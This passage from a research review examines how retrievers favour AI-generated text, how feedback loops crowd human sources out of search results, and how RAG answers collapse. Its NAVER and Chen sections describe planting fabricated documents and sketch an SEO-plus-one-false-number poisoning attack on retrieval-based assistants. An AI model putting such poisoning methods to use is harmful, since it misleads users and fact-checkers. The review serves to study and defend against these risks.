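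The text used for fine-tuning can also determine whether a retriever favors human or AI-generated text. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned Contriever on human passages from NQ320K, it strongly favored human text (+96.4%). When they used Llama 2's rewrites of those passages instead, it favored AI-generated text (−49.7%). A developer who trains a retriever on today's web could therefore unintentionally strengthen its preference for AI-generated pages.

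Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked as relevant or not, typically in MS MARCO, favored AI-generated text on every collection. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed. GTE favored AI-generated text on 13 collections, while BCE favored human text on 12.

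Huang and colleagues measure something closer to exposure, the AI-generated share of the top results. They weight the result in position $i$ by $1/\log_2(1+i)$ and subtract the AI-generated share of the total weight in the top five from the human share. If the difference is $\Delta$, the AI-generated share is $(1-\Delta)/2$. On the three claim-checking collections, FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact, the five biased retrievers gave AI-generated text between 50.5% and 65.7% of the weight, with a median of about 52%. The indexes held a rewrite for each human passage. Another retriever, BCE, gave AI-generated text only 18% on Climate-FEVER. The choice of retriever can therefore matter more to a grounding check than the average bias.

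Retrievers probably favor AI-generated text because of a shortcut they learn in training. Huang and colleagues found that the passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable and use slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. AI-generated rewrites differ from their human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to score passages with these features higher, because the features help identify relevant passages in training, will also score AI-generated text higher.

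To test whether training data contributes to the bias, Huang and colleagues trained retrievers that differed only in their negative examples, the passages a retriever learns to score low. When the negatives were passages marked as relevant to other queries, they were similar in style to the positive examples, and the average preference was only −0.023. Using only negatives mined from the wider collection strengthened it to −0.109. The low-bias version also retrieved less accurately. Changing the negatives also changes how hard the training is, so they call the training data a plausible contributor to the bias and not its sole cause.

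They also propose a correction for retrievers already in use. They average the difference between the embeddings of AI-generated passages and their human originals, then remove that component from every passage's embedding. On five collections this cut ANCE's average bias from −0.093 to −0.009, but TAS-B's only from −0.150 to −0.098.

Perplexity has a smaller role in this account than in Wang and colleagues'. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, its correlation with the relevance score was between −0.021 and −0.033. An effect that weak could still decide a near tie between a passage and its paraphrase. Xion and Nejdl tested such pairs, measuring perplexity with each retriever's own encoder, and found that the more predictable version scored higher about half the time or less. The fine-tuned Contriever scored it higher in 46.1% of pairs on SciFact, even though that retriever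 favored AI-generated text. The perplexity values may be unreliable, because the method attaches BERT's original word-prediction layer to an encoder that has since changed. Still, these retrievers probably don't respond to predictability alone.

### What source bias means for a grounding check

None of these experiments on source bias tested Google's ranking or the search behind ChatGPT, and commercial engines also use signals such as links between sites. The experiments therefore don't show whether ChatGPT cites more AI-generated pages than a neutral search would. If an operator uses a biased retriever, a grounding check is more likely to use AI-generated evidence.

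The bias does not make that evidence more likely to be false. In the paired design, the rewrite makes the same claims as the original, so a checker should reach the same verdict from either. The bias becomes dangerous when the two sources disagree, as the museum's website and the AI-generated article do about the opening date. A biased retriever may rank the article first, and a checker that reads only the top result will then accept the wrong date. If the article is the only source, even an unbiased retriever will return it.

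## Ten rounds of feeding answers back into the index: the 2024 simulation

The paired-rewrite experiments test a search system once, on a fixed index. On the web, an assistant's answer can become a page that another assistant retrieves, so a small ranking advantage may grow over time. In 2024 Chen and colleagues simulated this loop with five chat models that were current in 2023. They asked the models the same questions in each of ten rounds and added every answer to the index before the next round. Human-written documents almost vanished from the top search results. For questions the models got wrong, the right answer largely vanished too.

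The study takes its title from the spiral of silence, a theory that Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974. She argued that people keep quiet about views that might isolate them, which makes the dominant opinion look stronger than it is. In the simulation, the human documents stay in the index but end up ranked too low for a model to read, without anyone choosing to keep quiet.

### How the loop works

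Chen and colleagues drew 200 questions at random from each of four standard test sets: Natural Questions (NQ), WebQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. They generated answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 2 13B, Qwen 14B, Baichuan2 13B and ChatGLM3 6B, where "B" stands for billион parameters. They tested ten search setups. Four used a single retriever (BM25, Contriever, LLM-Embedder or BGE), and the other six combined BM25 or BGE with one of three re-rankers.

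Each run had the same steps:

1. The researchers measure performance on an index that contains only human-written documents.
2. Each model writes a 100-word "background document" for each question from memory, and the researchers add all of these to the index. This is the index for round 1.
3. The search system returns the five highest-ranked documents for each question.
4. Each model reads those five documents and writes a new 100-word document that answers the question. The prompt tells it to use its own knowledge as well.
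5. A script removes phrases that would reveal the writer, such as "As an AI language model", using a list of more than 40.
6. The researchers add the new documents to the index and return to step 3.

In each round, five models each answer the same 800 questions, adding 4,000 documents to the index. By round 10, the index holds about 50 AI-generated documents per question. The models and retrievers stay the same throughout. Because all five models share one index, each reads a mix of its own answers and those of the other four.

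### Measuring retrieval and answers

Chen and colleagues score retrieval with Acc@5, the share of questions for which a correct answer appears in the top five documents. If $Q$ is the set of questions and $a_q$ is the correct answer to question $q$, then

$$\text{Acc@5} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of the top five documents for } q \text{ contains } a_q\right]$$

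The bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Acc@20 is the same measure for the top twenty. Exact match scores each of the models' answers 1 if it contains the correct answer in full and 0 if it doesn't.

Both measures check for a string of words, so a text can score as correct without supporting the correct answer. For *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a passage on the minimum COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness that would satisfy the US health official Anthony Fauci in June 2020. The accepted answer was 70 to 75 percent. GPT-3.5 wrote that he would be satisfied with 50%, and that 70-75% would be ideal. If the passage had been worded slightly differently, exact match would have counted it as correct.

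In one variant of their simulation, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether each text supported the correct answer. Its judgments correlated with exact match at 0.53 to 0.84, depending on the question set. Exact match is therefore a rough measure, good enough for comparing averages across rounds but less reliable for any single answer.

### The early gain

At first, the added documents seemed to improve search. On TriviaQA, BM25's Acc@5 rose from 62.5% (125 questions) on the human-only index to 82.0% (164 questions) in round 1. Acc@5 rose in 31 of the 40 combinations of search setup and question set, stayed the same in one and fell in eight. All eight falls were on NQ or PopQA, and none was statistically significant.

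The index now contained answers that models had generated from what they learned in training, and each document with a correct answer counted as a hit, even though BM25 had not become any better at finding human-written documents. These hits are useful to someone who only wants the answer, but much less useful for checking grounding, because the documents only repeat what a model learned in training.

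In round 1, AI-generated documents made up 80.7% to 85.6% of BGE's top five results, depending on the question set, and 19.6% to 57.6% of BM25's. These figures measure exposure, not source bias, because the models had written the documents to answer exactly these questions.

The models answered more TriviaQA questions correctly with the added documents than without them. They did worse on NQ and PopQA, except when BM25 was the retriever.

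### Retrieval gets worse, answers don't

After the initial gain, retrieval got worse, with Acc@5 falling by an average of 21.4% on NQ and 19.4% on PopQA between rounds 1 and 10. These are probably relative changes, because Chen and colleagues describe BM25's rise from 62.5% to 82.0% as an improvement of 31.2%. Exact match barely changed, so the models kept answering about as many questions correctly even as search found the right answer less and less often.

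The human-written share of the top 50 results fell below 10% on all four question sets. This figure mostly reflects how many documents the models had added, rather than a strong retriever bias toward AI-generated text. By round 10, the index held about 50 AI-generated documents for each question, enough to fill the top 50. Even a retriever with no source bias would have left almost no room for human text if it ranked every document written for the question first.

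The top results also became more alike. Chen and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which compares each document with the others and rises as they share more three-word sequences. The score rose over the rounds on every question set and then levelled off.

### Would better models have stopped the decline?

In the main experiment, the same five models write every round. On the real web, newer models replace older ones, so Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which the models improve. It used BM25 on NQ and WebQ. Small versions of Qwen1.5, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, supplied the first three rounds. Models with 7 billion parameters took over in round 4, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and two models with 13 and 14 billion parameters in round 8. The results for NQ were:

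| Round | Models writing | Human share of top five | Acc@20 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B to 4B | 77.7% | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 0.5B to 4B | 27.2% | 64.0% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 7B | 18.0% | 63.0% | 32.5% |
| 7 | 7B | 10.1% | 55.5% | 30.7% |
| 8 | 13B, 14B and GPT-3.5 | 8.6% | 52.0% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 13B, 14B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8% | 47.5% | 33.7% |

Most of the human text had dropped out of the top five results by round 3, when only the smallest models were generating text. The human share fell more slowly on WebQ, from 87.0% to 19.2%.

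Better models improved the answers but not the search results. Before the researchers added any AI-generated text, BM25 found the right answer in its top twenty results for 67.0% of the 200 NQ questions. By round 10, this had fallen to 47.5%, or 39 fewer questions, although every human document was still in the index. Exact-match scores rose over the same rounds, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the models' own abilities. If that is right, the larger models answered many questions from memory, and the retrieved documents contributed little to their success.

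Text by the weak models also kept ranking highly after they stopped writing. The three smallest models wrote nothing after round 3, but their text still made up 28.4% of the top five on NQ at the end of the run, nearly five times the human share. The smallest alone supplied 12.5%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supplied only 0.9%, no doubt partly because its documents had been in the index for fewer rounds. Replacing a model stops it from adding new errors, but its old ones stay in the index until someone removes them.

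### How the evidence splits

The finding closest to circular grounding comes from comparing the top five documents for questions the models answered correctly with those for questions they answered wrongly. Chen and colleagues present this finding for NQ and report the same trend on the other datasets.

In the early rounds, when a model answered correctly, anywhere from one to five of the documents contained the right answer. When it answered wrongly, often none did, but for many questions one or two still did. By round 10, nearly all the documents for correctly answered questions contained the right answer, and almost none of those for wrongly answered questions did.

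A plausible explanation is that each round's answers become the next round's evidence. Suppose one of the five documents has the right answer, but most of the models follow the other four and answer wrongly. The index then gains several more documents without the right answer, all written for this question, and these push the correct document further down. The rankings fit this account. For wrongly answered questions, the first document with the right answer fell over the rounds, whether it was human-written or AI-generated. For correctly answered questions, AI-generated documents with the right answer rose slightly, but human-written ones still fell.

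Most answers soon settled as either right or wrong. Many switched between the first two rounds, but switches then became rarer, until fewer than two questions in 200 changed in either direction from one round to the next.

The split also explains how Acc@5 could fall while exact match stayed level. In a hypothetical set of 200 questions, the models answer 100 correctly, and all 100 have a document with the right answer in the top five. Of the 100 they answer wrongly, 40 also have such a document, but the models do not use it. Acc@5 is 140 out of 200, or 70%. If 30 of those 40 questions lose the document, Acc@5 falls to 55%, a relative drop of 21%, but exact match stays at 50% because the models were already getting those questions wrong.

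The loss of those 30 documents does not affect the models' accuracy, but it matters a great deal for a grounding check, because they were the ones that could have contradicted a wrong answer. A skeptical user who opened the sources would not see them either.

### One wrong answer, from round 1 to round 10

Chen and colleagues report averages and don't follow any single question, so the example below is invented, though it starts from the real error about Fauci's hopes for a vaccine. The number of human documents in each round is the NQ average from the version with improving models, rounded to a whole number. The table assumes that every AI-generated passage repeats the 50 percent figure and that a grounding check is testing the claim "In June 2020, Fauci hoped for a vaccine that was at least 50 percent effective."

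| Round | Top five documents | What the grounding check reads |
|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | Five news reports, one of which gives 70 to 75 percent | One source against the claim |
| 1 | Four news reports, one with 70 to 75 percent, and one AI-generated passage | One source for, one against |
| 2 | Two news reports, one with 70 to 75 percent, and three AI-generated passages | Three sources for, one against |
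| 3 to 7 | One news report on vaccine trials in general and four AI-generated passages | Four sources for, none against |
| 8 to 10 | Five AI-generated passages | Five sources for, none against |

In round 1, a careful checker such as ElementCheck would not pass the claim. In round 2, the verdict depends on how the checker handles disagreement, and a checker that follows the majority would accept the error. From round 3 on, the checker would find no disagreement.

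The number of supporting documents grows from one to five, though no one has looked up what Fauci said. The news report with the correct figure is still in the index, perhaps ranked thirtieth, and a checker that read only the top five results would miss it. Rewording the search might not help much either, since the index now holds dozens of passages written to answer this question.

### When the first documents are deliberately false

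In the main experiment, the models try to answer correctly, but Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when somebody plants false answers. For each question, GPT-3.5-Turbo made up five short, plausible wrong answers, and the researchers picked one at random. Each of the five models then had to write a document supporting that answer without mentioning the correct one. These documents replaced those the models had written from memory for round 1. The loop then ran as before, with no further instructions to mislead.

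The models did not reliably write documents that supported the false answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo classified only 48% to 64% of the planted documents, depending on the question set, as supporting the false answer, and a few as supporting the correct one.

Even so, on NQ and PopQA, more of the system's answers supported the planted falsehood than the correct answer, and the falsehood kept appearing in later rounds. As the rounds went on, the system gave slightly more correct answers and slightly fewer planted ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that this improvement came from the models' own knowledge or from accurate human documents retrieved early on. BM25 was less susceptible to the planted answers than the three neural retrievers in this test. On NQ, planted documents filled 26.7% of its top five places, compared with 65.8% for LLM-Embedder.

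This variant is better evidence for circular grounding than the main experiment in one respect. The researchers knew which false answer they had planted, so they measured how often that particular error came back and not just how often the right answer was missing.

Five planted documents per question is a lot for a system that reads only five documents. The year before, Pan and colleagues added just one fake document per question to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so that fakes made up less than 0.01% of the total. In a system that searched with BM25 and read 100 passages per question, the share of correct answers fell from 41.2% to 32.9%. The share of fakes in the whole index is a poor measure of the risk, because each fake competes only with the few passages on its own subject.

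Pan and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions without being given a false answer to support. Accuracy fell only slightly on the Wikipedia questions, from 41.2% to 39.3%, but it fell from 29.0% to 18.9% on questions about COVID-19 news. Unintended errors can therefore do serious damage on subjects where the model that writes the documents is often wrong.

### How closely the simulation resembles the web

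The simulated web receives no new human text after the start, whereas people keep publishing on the real web and sometimes correct mistakes. The decline in the simulation is also much faster than anything researchers have measured outside it. Druck and Smith estimated that the AI-generated share of ChatGPT's references rose by less than four percentage points between January and June 2026. A round doesn't represent a fixed amount of real time, so the ten rounds can't forecast when human text might disappear from search results.

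The simulation also adds every answer to the index, right or wrong. In practice, most chatbot answers are never published, and some people check them before publishing. The web also doesn't usually receive 50 short documents that all answer one question in its exact wording, though the marketing questions that Druck and Smith studied may come closest to this. For obscure subjects, such as the small-town museum, the first few rounds are probably a better guide than the later ones.

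Another limitation is that the models are old, since even the version with improving models ends with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The prompt called for an answer every time and did not suggest searching again or declining when the documents conflicted. A current assistant that can open more pages might find the correct figure in round 2 and stop the error. Operators can also filter what the models read. Chen and colleagues tried two filters, which slowed the decline without stopping it. In *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, Huang, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose a detector trained for this purpose.

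Chen and colleagues never ran a grounding check, which is the most important gap for this subject. The idea that the loop would lead a checker to confirm false claims is an inference from the split in the evidence, and one step of it is uncertain. A document without the right answer may not contain the model's wrong answer. It could be vague or give a different wrong answer. If the five documents for a question gave five different dates, a checker would find conflict rather than confirmation. The models probably did come to agree, because from round 1 on they all read the same five documents before answering, and the results grew more alike in wording. But similarly worded documents can still give different dates, and only the variant with planted answers tracked a specific error.

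A fairly simple direct test would be to run a checker such as SAFE on each round's wrong answers, using that round's index, and see whether it passes more of them in later rounds. Researchers could also run the checker before step 6 and publish only the answers that pass. It would probably catch the most errors in the first rounds, while the top five still contained the right answer to many of the questions the models got wrong.

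## Adding synthetic articles to web search results: the 2026 NAVER experiment

The 2024 simulation filled its index with short answers to test questions. A website that wants search traffic is more likely to take pages that already rank well and use a model to combine them into a new article. Yu and colleagues at NAVER, which runs a leading South Korean search engine, tested the effect of adding such articles to search results. By the end of their experiment, about eight of the top ten results were AI-generated, but the system answered about as many questions correctly as before.

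### Two sets of articles

Yu and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from MS MARCO, each with a human-validated reference answer. For each question, they fetched ten pages through Google's search interface and extracted the text. GPT-5-nano then wrote two sets of 20 articles per question.

For the first set, the model received a random combination of the ten original pages and merged them into one article. Its instructions were to act as a specialist in search engine optimization (SEO), the craft of making pages rank well, and to include distinctive keywords from those pages. For the second, adversarial set, the model wrote a clickbait draft without access to the original pages, then replaced names, numbers and other facts with plausible but wrong ones while keeping the prose fluent.

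The researchers tested each set separately. In each of 20 rounds, they added one article per question, so the candidates for each question grew from 10 documents to 30. BM25 and GPT-5-nano, the latter acting as an "LLM ranker", ranked the candidates. GPT-5-nano also wrote an answer with citations, and GPT-5-mini compared it with the reference.

Yu and colleagues tracked the AI-generated share among all the candidates (the pool share, which is $n/(n+10)$ after $n$ rounds), in the top ten results (the exposure share) and among the documents cited (the citation share). The results for the SEO articles were:

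| Ranker | Round | Pool share | Exposure share | Citation share | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| LLM | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| LLM | 5 | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| LLM | 10 | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| LLM | 20 | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

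### How much the rankers amplified the articles

With BM25, exposure exceeded the pool share by 18 percentage points in round 10 and by only 14 in round 20. That looks like a weakening preference, but a share gets harder to raise as it nears 100%. Odds avoid this problem. If $P$ is the pool share and $E$ the exposure share, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{E/(1-E)}{P/(1-P)}$$

In round 10 the pool held one SEO article for every original page, and the top ten held $0.681/0.319 = 2.13$ articles per page, so the odds ratio is 2.13. In round 20 the pool held two articles per page and the top ten held $0.8095/0.1905 = 4.25$, so the odds ratio is 2.12. BM25 therefore favored the SEO articles about equally in both rounds, and their exposure rose only because the pool held more of them.

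In round 20, an average of 8.1 of the 20 SEO articles (40%) and 1.9 of the ten original pages (19%) reached the top ten. An SEO article was therefore about 2.1 times as likely as an original page to get in.

In round 5 the ratio was only 1.5, but its maximum was 2.0. Each question had only five synthetic articles, so they could fill at most half of the top ten. On average, 4.3 of the five appeared there.

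The LLM ranker's odds ratios were 1.6, 3.2 and 2.0 in rounds 5, 10 and 20. Yu and colleagues write that its exposure share was consistently higher than BM25's, but their table shows it slightly lower in round 20, at 80.0% against 81.0%. The synthetic articles gained exposure faster under the LLM ranker, but their final share was about the same under both rankers.

GPT-5-nano also cited the synthetic articles at a higher rate than the other documents it read. In round 20 with BM25, they made up 81.0% of what it read and 87.0% of what it cited, an odds ratio of about 1.6. With the LLM ranker, the odds ratio was only 1.1. The difference may reflect a bias toward text generated by the same model, but GPT-5-nano may equally have cited the documents that answered the question most directly, or those at the top of the list.

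These results do not show source bias in the strict sense, because the articles and the original pages were not equally relevant. In the keyword tests by Huang and colleagues, BM25 favored human text for human-written queries like those in MS MARCO. Here it favored the synthetic articles, probably because the prompt led to articles stuffed with distinctive words from the original pages. Google had returned those pages for the question, so their distinctive words likely include the question's own, and BM25 ranks text higher when it repeats words from the query.

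### Why the answers stayed accurate

On average, the SEO articles were better evidence than the pages they displaced. GPT-5-mini judged 66.8% of them correct against the reference answer, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. The other 48% of original pages were not necessarily false, because pages that never addressed the question presumably failed too.

Merging pages can produce this improvement even if the model adds no knowledge. Suppose five of a question's ten pages contain the right answer and an article draws on three of the ten at random. The chance that at least one of those three has the answer is about 92%, compared with 50% for a single page. The gain from the articles in the experiment was much smaller, perhaps because the model left out some answers or because many questions had few good pages to draw on.

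If the documents that BM25 chose were as accurate as the average document in their sets, the share of correct documents in the top ten rose from 52% to about 64% by round 20, but GPT-5-nano's accuracy didn't rise. One likely reason is that the articles repeated the right answer for questions where an original page already had it, and GPT-5-nano was already getting most of those right. It may also have known many answers without reading any documents. Yu and colleagues don't report its score without documents, so the experiment can't show how much its answers depended on the search results.

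### What happened to the human sources

An operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change in sources. With BM25, the share of citations that went to the original pages fell from 100% to 13%, while accuracy changed by half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy" and describe it as a severe collapse in source diversity, but they report only the AI-generated share, not a measure of diversity. Twenty articles written by one model with one prompt are probably very similar, but how similar is unknown.

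For a grounding check, the loss of independent sources is more serious. Suppose that one of ten pages about the small-town museum gives the wrong opening year, 1943, and the other nine don't mention the year. If each of the 20 SEO articles draws on three pages at random, about six will draw on the page with the error. If all six repeat the date, a checker can find seven documents that support 1943, all based on one page. A correct date on a single page would be repeated just as often, which is why the SEO articles could do well on average, but the number of agreeing documents wouldn't show a checker whether a date was correct.

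### The adversarial articles

The results for the adversarial set look very different:

| Ranker | Round | Pool share | Exposure share | Citation share | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 24.3% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| LLM | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| LLM | 5 | 33% | 0.02% | 0.0% | 66.6% |
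| LLM | 10 | 50% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| LLM | 20 | 67% | 0.09% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

BM25 selected roughly two adversarial articles per question in the later rounds. Yu and colleagues treat this as a critical vulnerability because large systems can run BM25, while an LLM ranker often takes too much compute. But even BM25 was much more likely to select original pages, with an odds ratio for the adversarial articles of about 0.3 in rounds 5 and 10 and 0.1 in round 20.

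The fall in exposure from 24% to 19% between rounds 10 and 20 is odd. The later pool contained every document in the earlier one plus ten more adversarial articles, so if each document had kept its score, the number of adversarial articles in the top ten could not have fallen. But BM25's word weights depend on the collection, and if the researchers recalculated them for each small pool, the new articles could have changed the ranking of the old ones. Ten extra pages would barely affect the weights in a web-sized index, so the drop is unlikely to carry over to a real search engine.

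The LLM ranker let in almost none of the adversarial articles, which took about nine of some 10,000 places across all the questions in round 20. Yu and colleagues credit the ranker with detecting low-quality content, but factual errors can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5-mini judged 38.4% of the adversarial articles correct, since the rewriting step often failed to remove the answer. A ranker that sorted documents by accuracy would have placed many of those articles above original pages that did not contain the answer.

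The two sets differ in several ways. The SEO articles drew on Google's top results and contained their keywords, whereas the adversarial ones began as clickbait written without any sources. Either ranker could have separated them by style or topic without detecting any false facts. The obvious attack would combine the two methods by merging the top ten pages into a well-optimized article and changing one number. Yu and colleagues did not test that, but their results for SEO articles suggest that such a page would rank well.

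The citations included almost no adversarial articles, which is reassuring for question answering but less so for grounding checks. Every search in the experiment began with a neutral question, whereas a checker such as VeriScore searches with the claim itself. If the claim is wrong, that search favors pages that repeat the error, as with the museum's date.

### Did the adversarial articles reduce accuracy?

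Yu and colleagues conclude that adversarial articles harm the final answers whichever ranker is used, but the evidence is weak for the LLM ranker. Its top ten consisted almost entirely of the original pages in every round, so GPT-5-nano received nearly the same documents each time, though perhaps in a different order. Accuracy still ranged from 66.6% to 69.0%. Differences of about two percentage points can apparently arise even when the documents barely change, and the LLM ranker's gain of 1.8 points from the SEO articles is no larger than that.

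BM25's decline from 68.2% to 65.6% is only a little larger, but it continued through every round in the table, which makes a real effect more plausible. GPT-5-nano rarely cited the adversarial articles, so they may have done damage by pushing useful pages out of the top ten. A model can also take a wrong figure from a document without citing it.

### One model family in every role

Because GPT-5 models filled every role, a shared preference for certain wording could have influenced every stage. BM25 is a useful control for the ranking stage, but the citation stage has no such control. BM25 contains no language model and still produced the same exposure to SEO articles as the LLM ranker, so high exposure doesn't depend on a model favoring its own text.

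*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) gives some idea of how far to trust the judge. It compared LLM judges with human ones on two standard search test sets and found that the LLM judges were more lenient and favored results from LLM-based rankers. A smaller, preliminary test in the same paper found no evidence that LLM judges were biased when assessing AI-generated text, although earlier studies had reported such a bias.

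Leniency would inflate the correctness figures for all three sets of documents but probably not reverse their order. GPT-5-mini also had reference answers to grade against, which left less room for subjective judgment than rating relevance would. The favoritism toward LLM rankers matters more for a minor result, the LLM ranker's lead over BM25 on the original pages alone (an NDCG@5 of 0.625 against 0.613). Google's pages came without human relevance labels, so an LLM presumably supplied the labels, and its preference could easily explain a lead that small.

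### How the pools compare with the real web

The experiment counts every page fetched from Google as human-written, which is probably wrong. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025 and could classify 18,169 of the websites in the results. At least 13.6% of those sites consisted mostly of AI-generated text. If Google's results for MS MARCO questions were similar, round 0 already contained some AI-generated pages, and the human share of the top ten in round 20 was below 19%. The odds ratio of 2.1 would still be a valid comparison of the added articles with the pages Google returned.

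Bing's rankings show no comparable advantage. Within the top 20 results, the mostly AI-generated sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others. He and colleagues read this as a sign that Bing doesn't penalize such sites much. Their figures don't measure whether it is easier or harder for AI-generated sites to reach the top 20.

The pools in the later rounds also contained far more AI-generated text than the web does on average. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of web pages were AI-generated in August 2026, which is close to the pool share in round 3, when each question had three synthetic articles and ten original pages. Exposure in that round could not exceed 30%, because three articles can fill only three of the ten places. A web search has far more candidates, so this limit does not apply. With an odds ratio of 2.1, a pool that is 24% AI-generated would produce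 an exposure share of about 40%.

Of the sources that four AI assistants cited, Allaham and Diakopoulos classified only about 16% as AI-generated. Citation rates don't measure exposure, and the candidate pages for questions about politics or health may include fewer AI-generated ones than the web as a whole. Still, the gap suggests that typical AI-generated pages lack the advantage of the NAVER articles, each of which was written to target a single question using the pages that already ranked for it. Yu and colleagues call for tests on the live web and propose filtering articles before they enter the index.

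### Articles that never feed on one another

Every SEO article drew on the original ten pages, so the twentieth was no further removed from them than the first. An error that GPT-5-nano introduced in round 4 could reach the answers but not the articles of round 5. This design favors stable accuracy because new copies of Google's results were added throughout the experiment. In the 2024 loop, by contrast, the models read earlier answers before writing new ones, and in Druck and Smith's simulations a model retrieves articles it wrote itself.

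A content farm that repeated the NAVER method on a live index would start to retrieve AI-generated pages in place of the original ones. If it built its next article from BM25's top ten results in round 20, about eight of the ten sources would already be AI-generated.

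## Models that retrieve their own articles: the 2026 RAG collapse simulations

In experiments published in August 2026, Druck and Smith simulated the loop that the NAVER experiment left out. A model answers a question from web pages, expands its answer into an article, and then has that article among its sources when it answers the question again. After a few rounds, it usually gives essentially the same answer every time. Druck and Smith call this RAG collapse, after model collapse, although their simulations involve no retraining.

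### How an answer becomes a source

Each simulation started with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question in January 2026. Druck and Smith left out questions with fewer than five such pages. The model received the text of the pages without their web addresses, in an order that changed every round. It answered the question ten times, citing its sources by number. Language models choose words partly at random, so the ten answers usually differed.

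The researchers then stripped the citations from an answer and told the same model to expand it into an online article without changing the answer. They fed these articles back to the model in three ways. In the Replace All design, ten articles made from ten answers replaced every source in the next round. In Replace One, a single article replaced one original page per round, so the originals were gone by about round 10. In Search, one article per round was added to a pool that kept the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages. Replace All ran for up to 10 rounds, Replace One for up to 20 and Search for up to 30.

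Search is the most realistic of these designs, because an article has to compete to be retrieved. In the other two, the model always receives its own article, which overstates how quickly a page on the live web would reach the model. However, Druck and Smith rejected several settings that made collapse faster in trial runs, such as feeding back the raw answers instead of articles.

### When do ten answers count as one?

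For comparison questions, Druck and Smith call a round collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same things, such as the same restaurants. This test is strict, since a single extra restaurant in one answer means the round doesn't count as collapsed.

Advice questions have no such list to compare, so GPT-5.2 judges whether two answers paraphrase each other. The round counts as collapsed if it finds a paraphrase in every pair it checks. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but it checks only ten of them to save money. If nine answers agreed and one didn't, a random sample of ten pairs would miss the odd one out about 8% of the time, so this test slightly overstates collapse.

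### The best Twitch streamers

One comparison question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" GPT-5.2 answered it using six pages, including a Wikipedia list of the most-followed channels. In round 1, Kai Cenat appeared in all ten answers, xQc in five and Squeezie in two.

By round 5 of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. The streamers named in every answer at the start still were. xQc was now in every answer too, while Ninja, who had been in many of the first answers, was in none. The answers stayed that way for the rest of the run.

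Chance can explain much of this. An answer picked at random in round 1 had an 80% chance of leaving out Squeezie and a 50% chance of leaving out xQc, and an article that faithfully expands that answer leaves out the same names. The model then amplifies whatever is common in its sources. Druck and Smith found that a name generally appears in a larger share of the answers than of the references, and that the effect levels off once about five of ten references include it. A name that appears in half the articles will therefore appear in nearly every answer, and so in nearly every later article.

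Popular names were more likely to survive, but some still disappeared. Across the simulations, between 7% and 10% of the names that had appeared in all ten initial answers were gone by the end. One was *Half-Life*, which disappeared from the answers to a question about the best video games of all time.

### How often the answers collapsed

Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. Some questions met the definition of collapse before the model had seen any of its own articles, perhaps because the original pages agreed. There were 126 such cases (8.2%), summed across the experiments. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed at the start and at the end.

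| Design | Model | Comparison questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% | 29.8% → 91.2% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% → 88.1% | 21.1% → 94.7% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% → 80.0% | 6.7% → 68.9% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% → 91.7% | 11.1% → 97.8% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% → 77.2% | 31.6% → 75.4% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% → 73.9% | 7.8% → 83.3% |

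ChatGPT used GPT-5.2 Chat at the time. The Search design accounts for about two-thirds of the simulations, and 75% of its runs ended in collapse, so the headline figure doesn't depend on the less realistic designs. The choice of when to end a run does affect the figure somewhat. In the largest Search experiments, which used GPT-5.2, Druck and Smith stopped a run once every pair they checked had matched for four rounds in a row, so it had no chance to recover.

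Gemini and Claude worked from the same questions and original pages, so their results are comparable. Gemini collapsed less often, and its answers were in a collapsed state in about 43% of rounds, compared with 64% to 69% for Claude. This may be because Gemini tended to include names that few of its references mentioned.

Surprisingly, a single self-written article produced most of the collapse. In round 2 of Replace One, only one of GPT-5.2 Chat's sources was its own article, making up between a tenth and a fifth of the total. The share of comparison questions that had collapsed still rose from 3.0% to 22.8%. With every source replaced, it was 28.7%.

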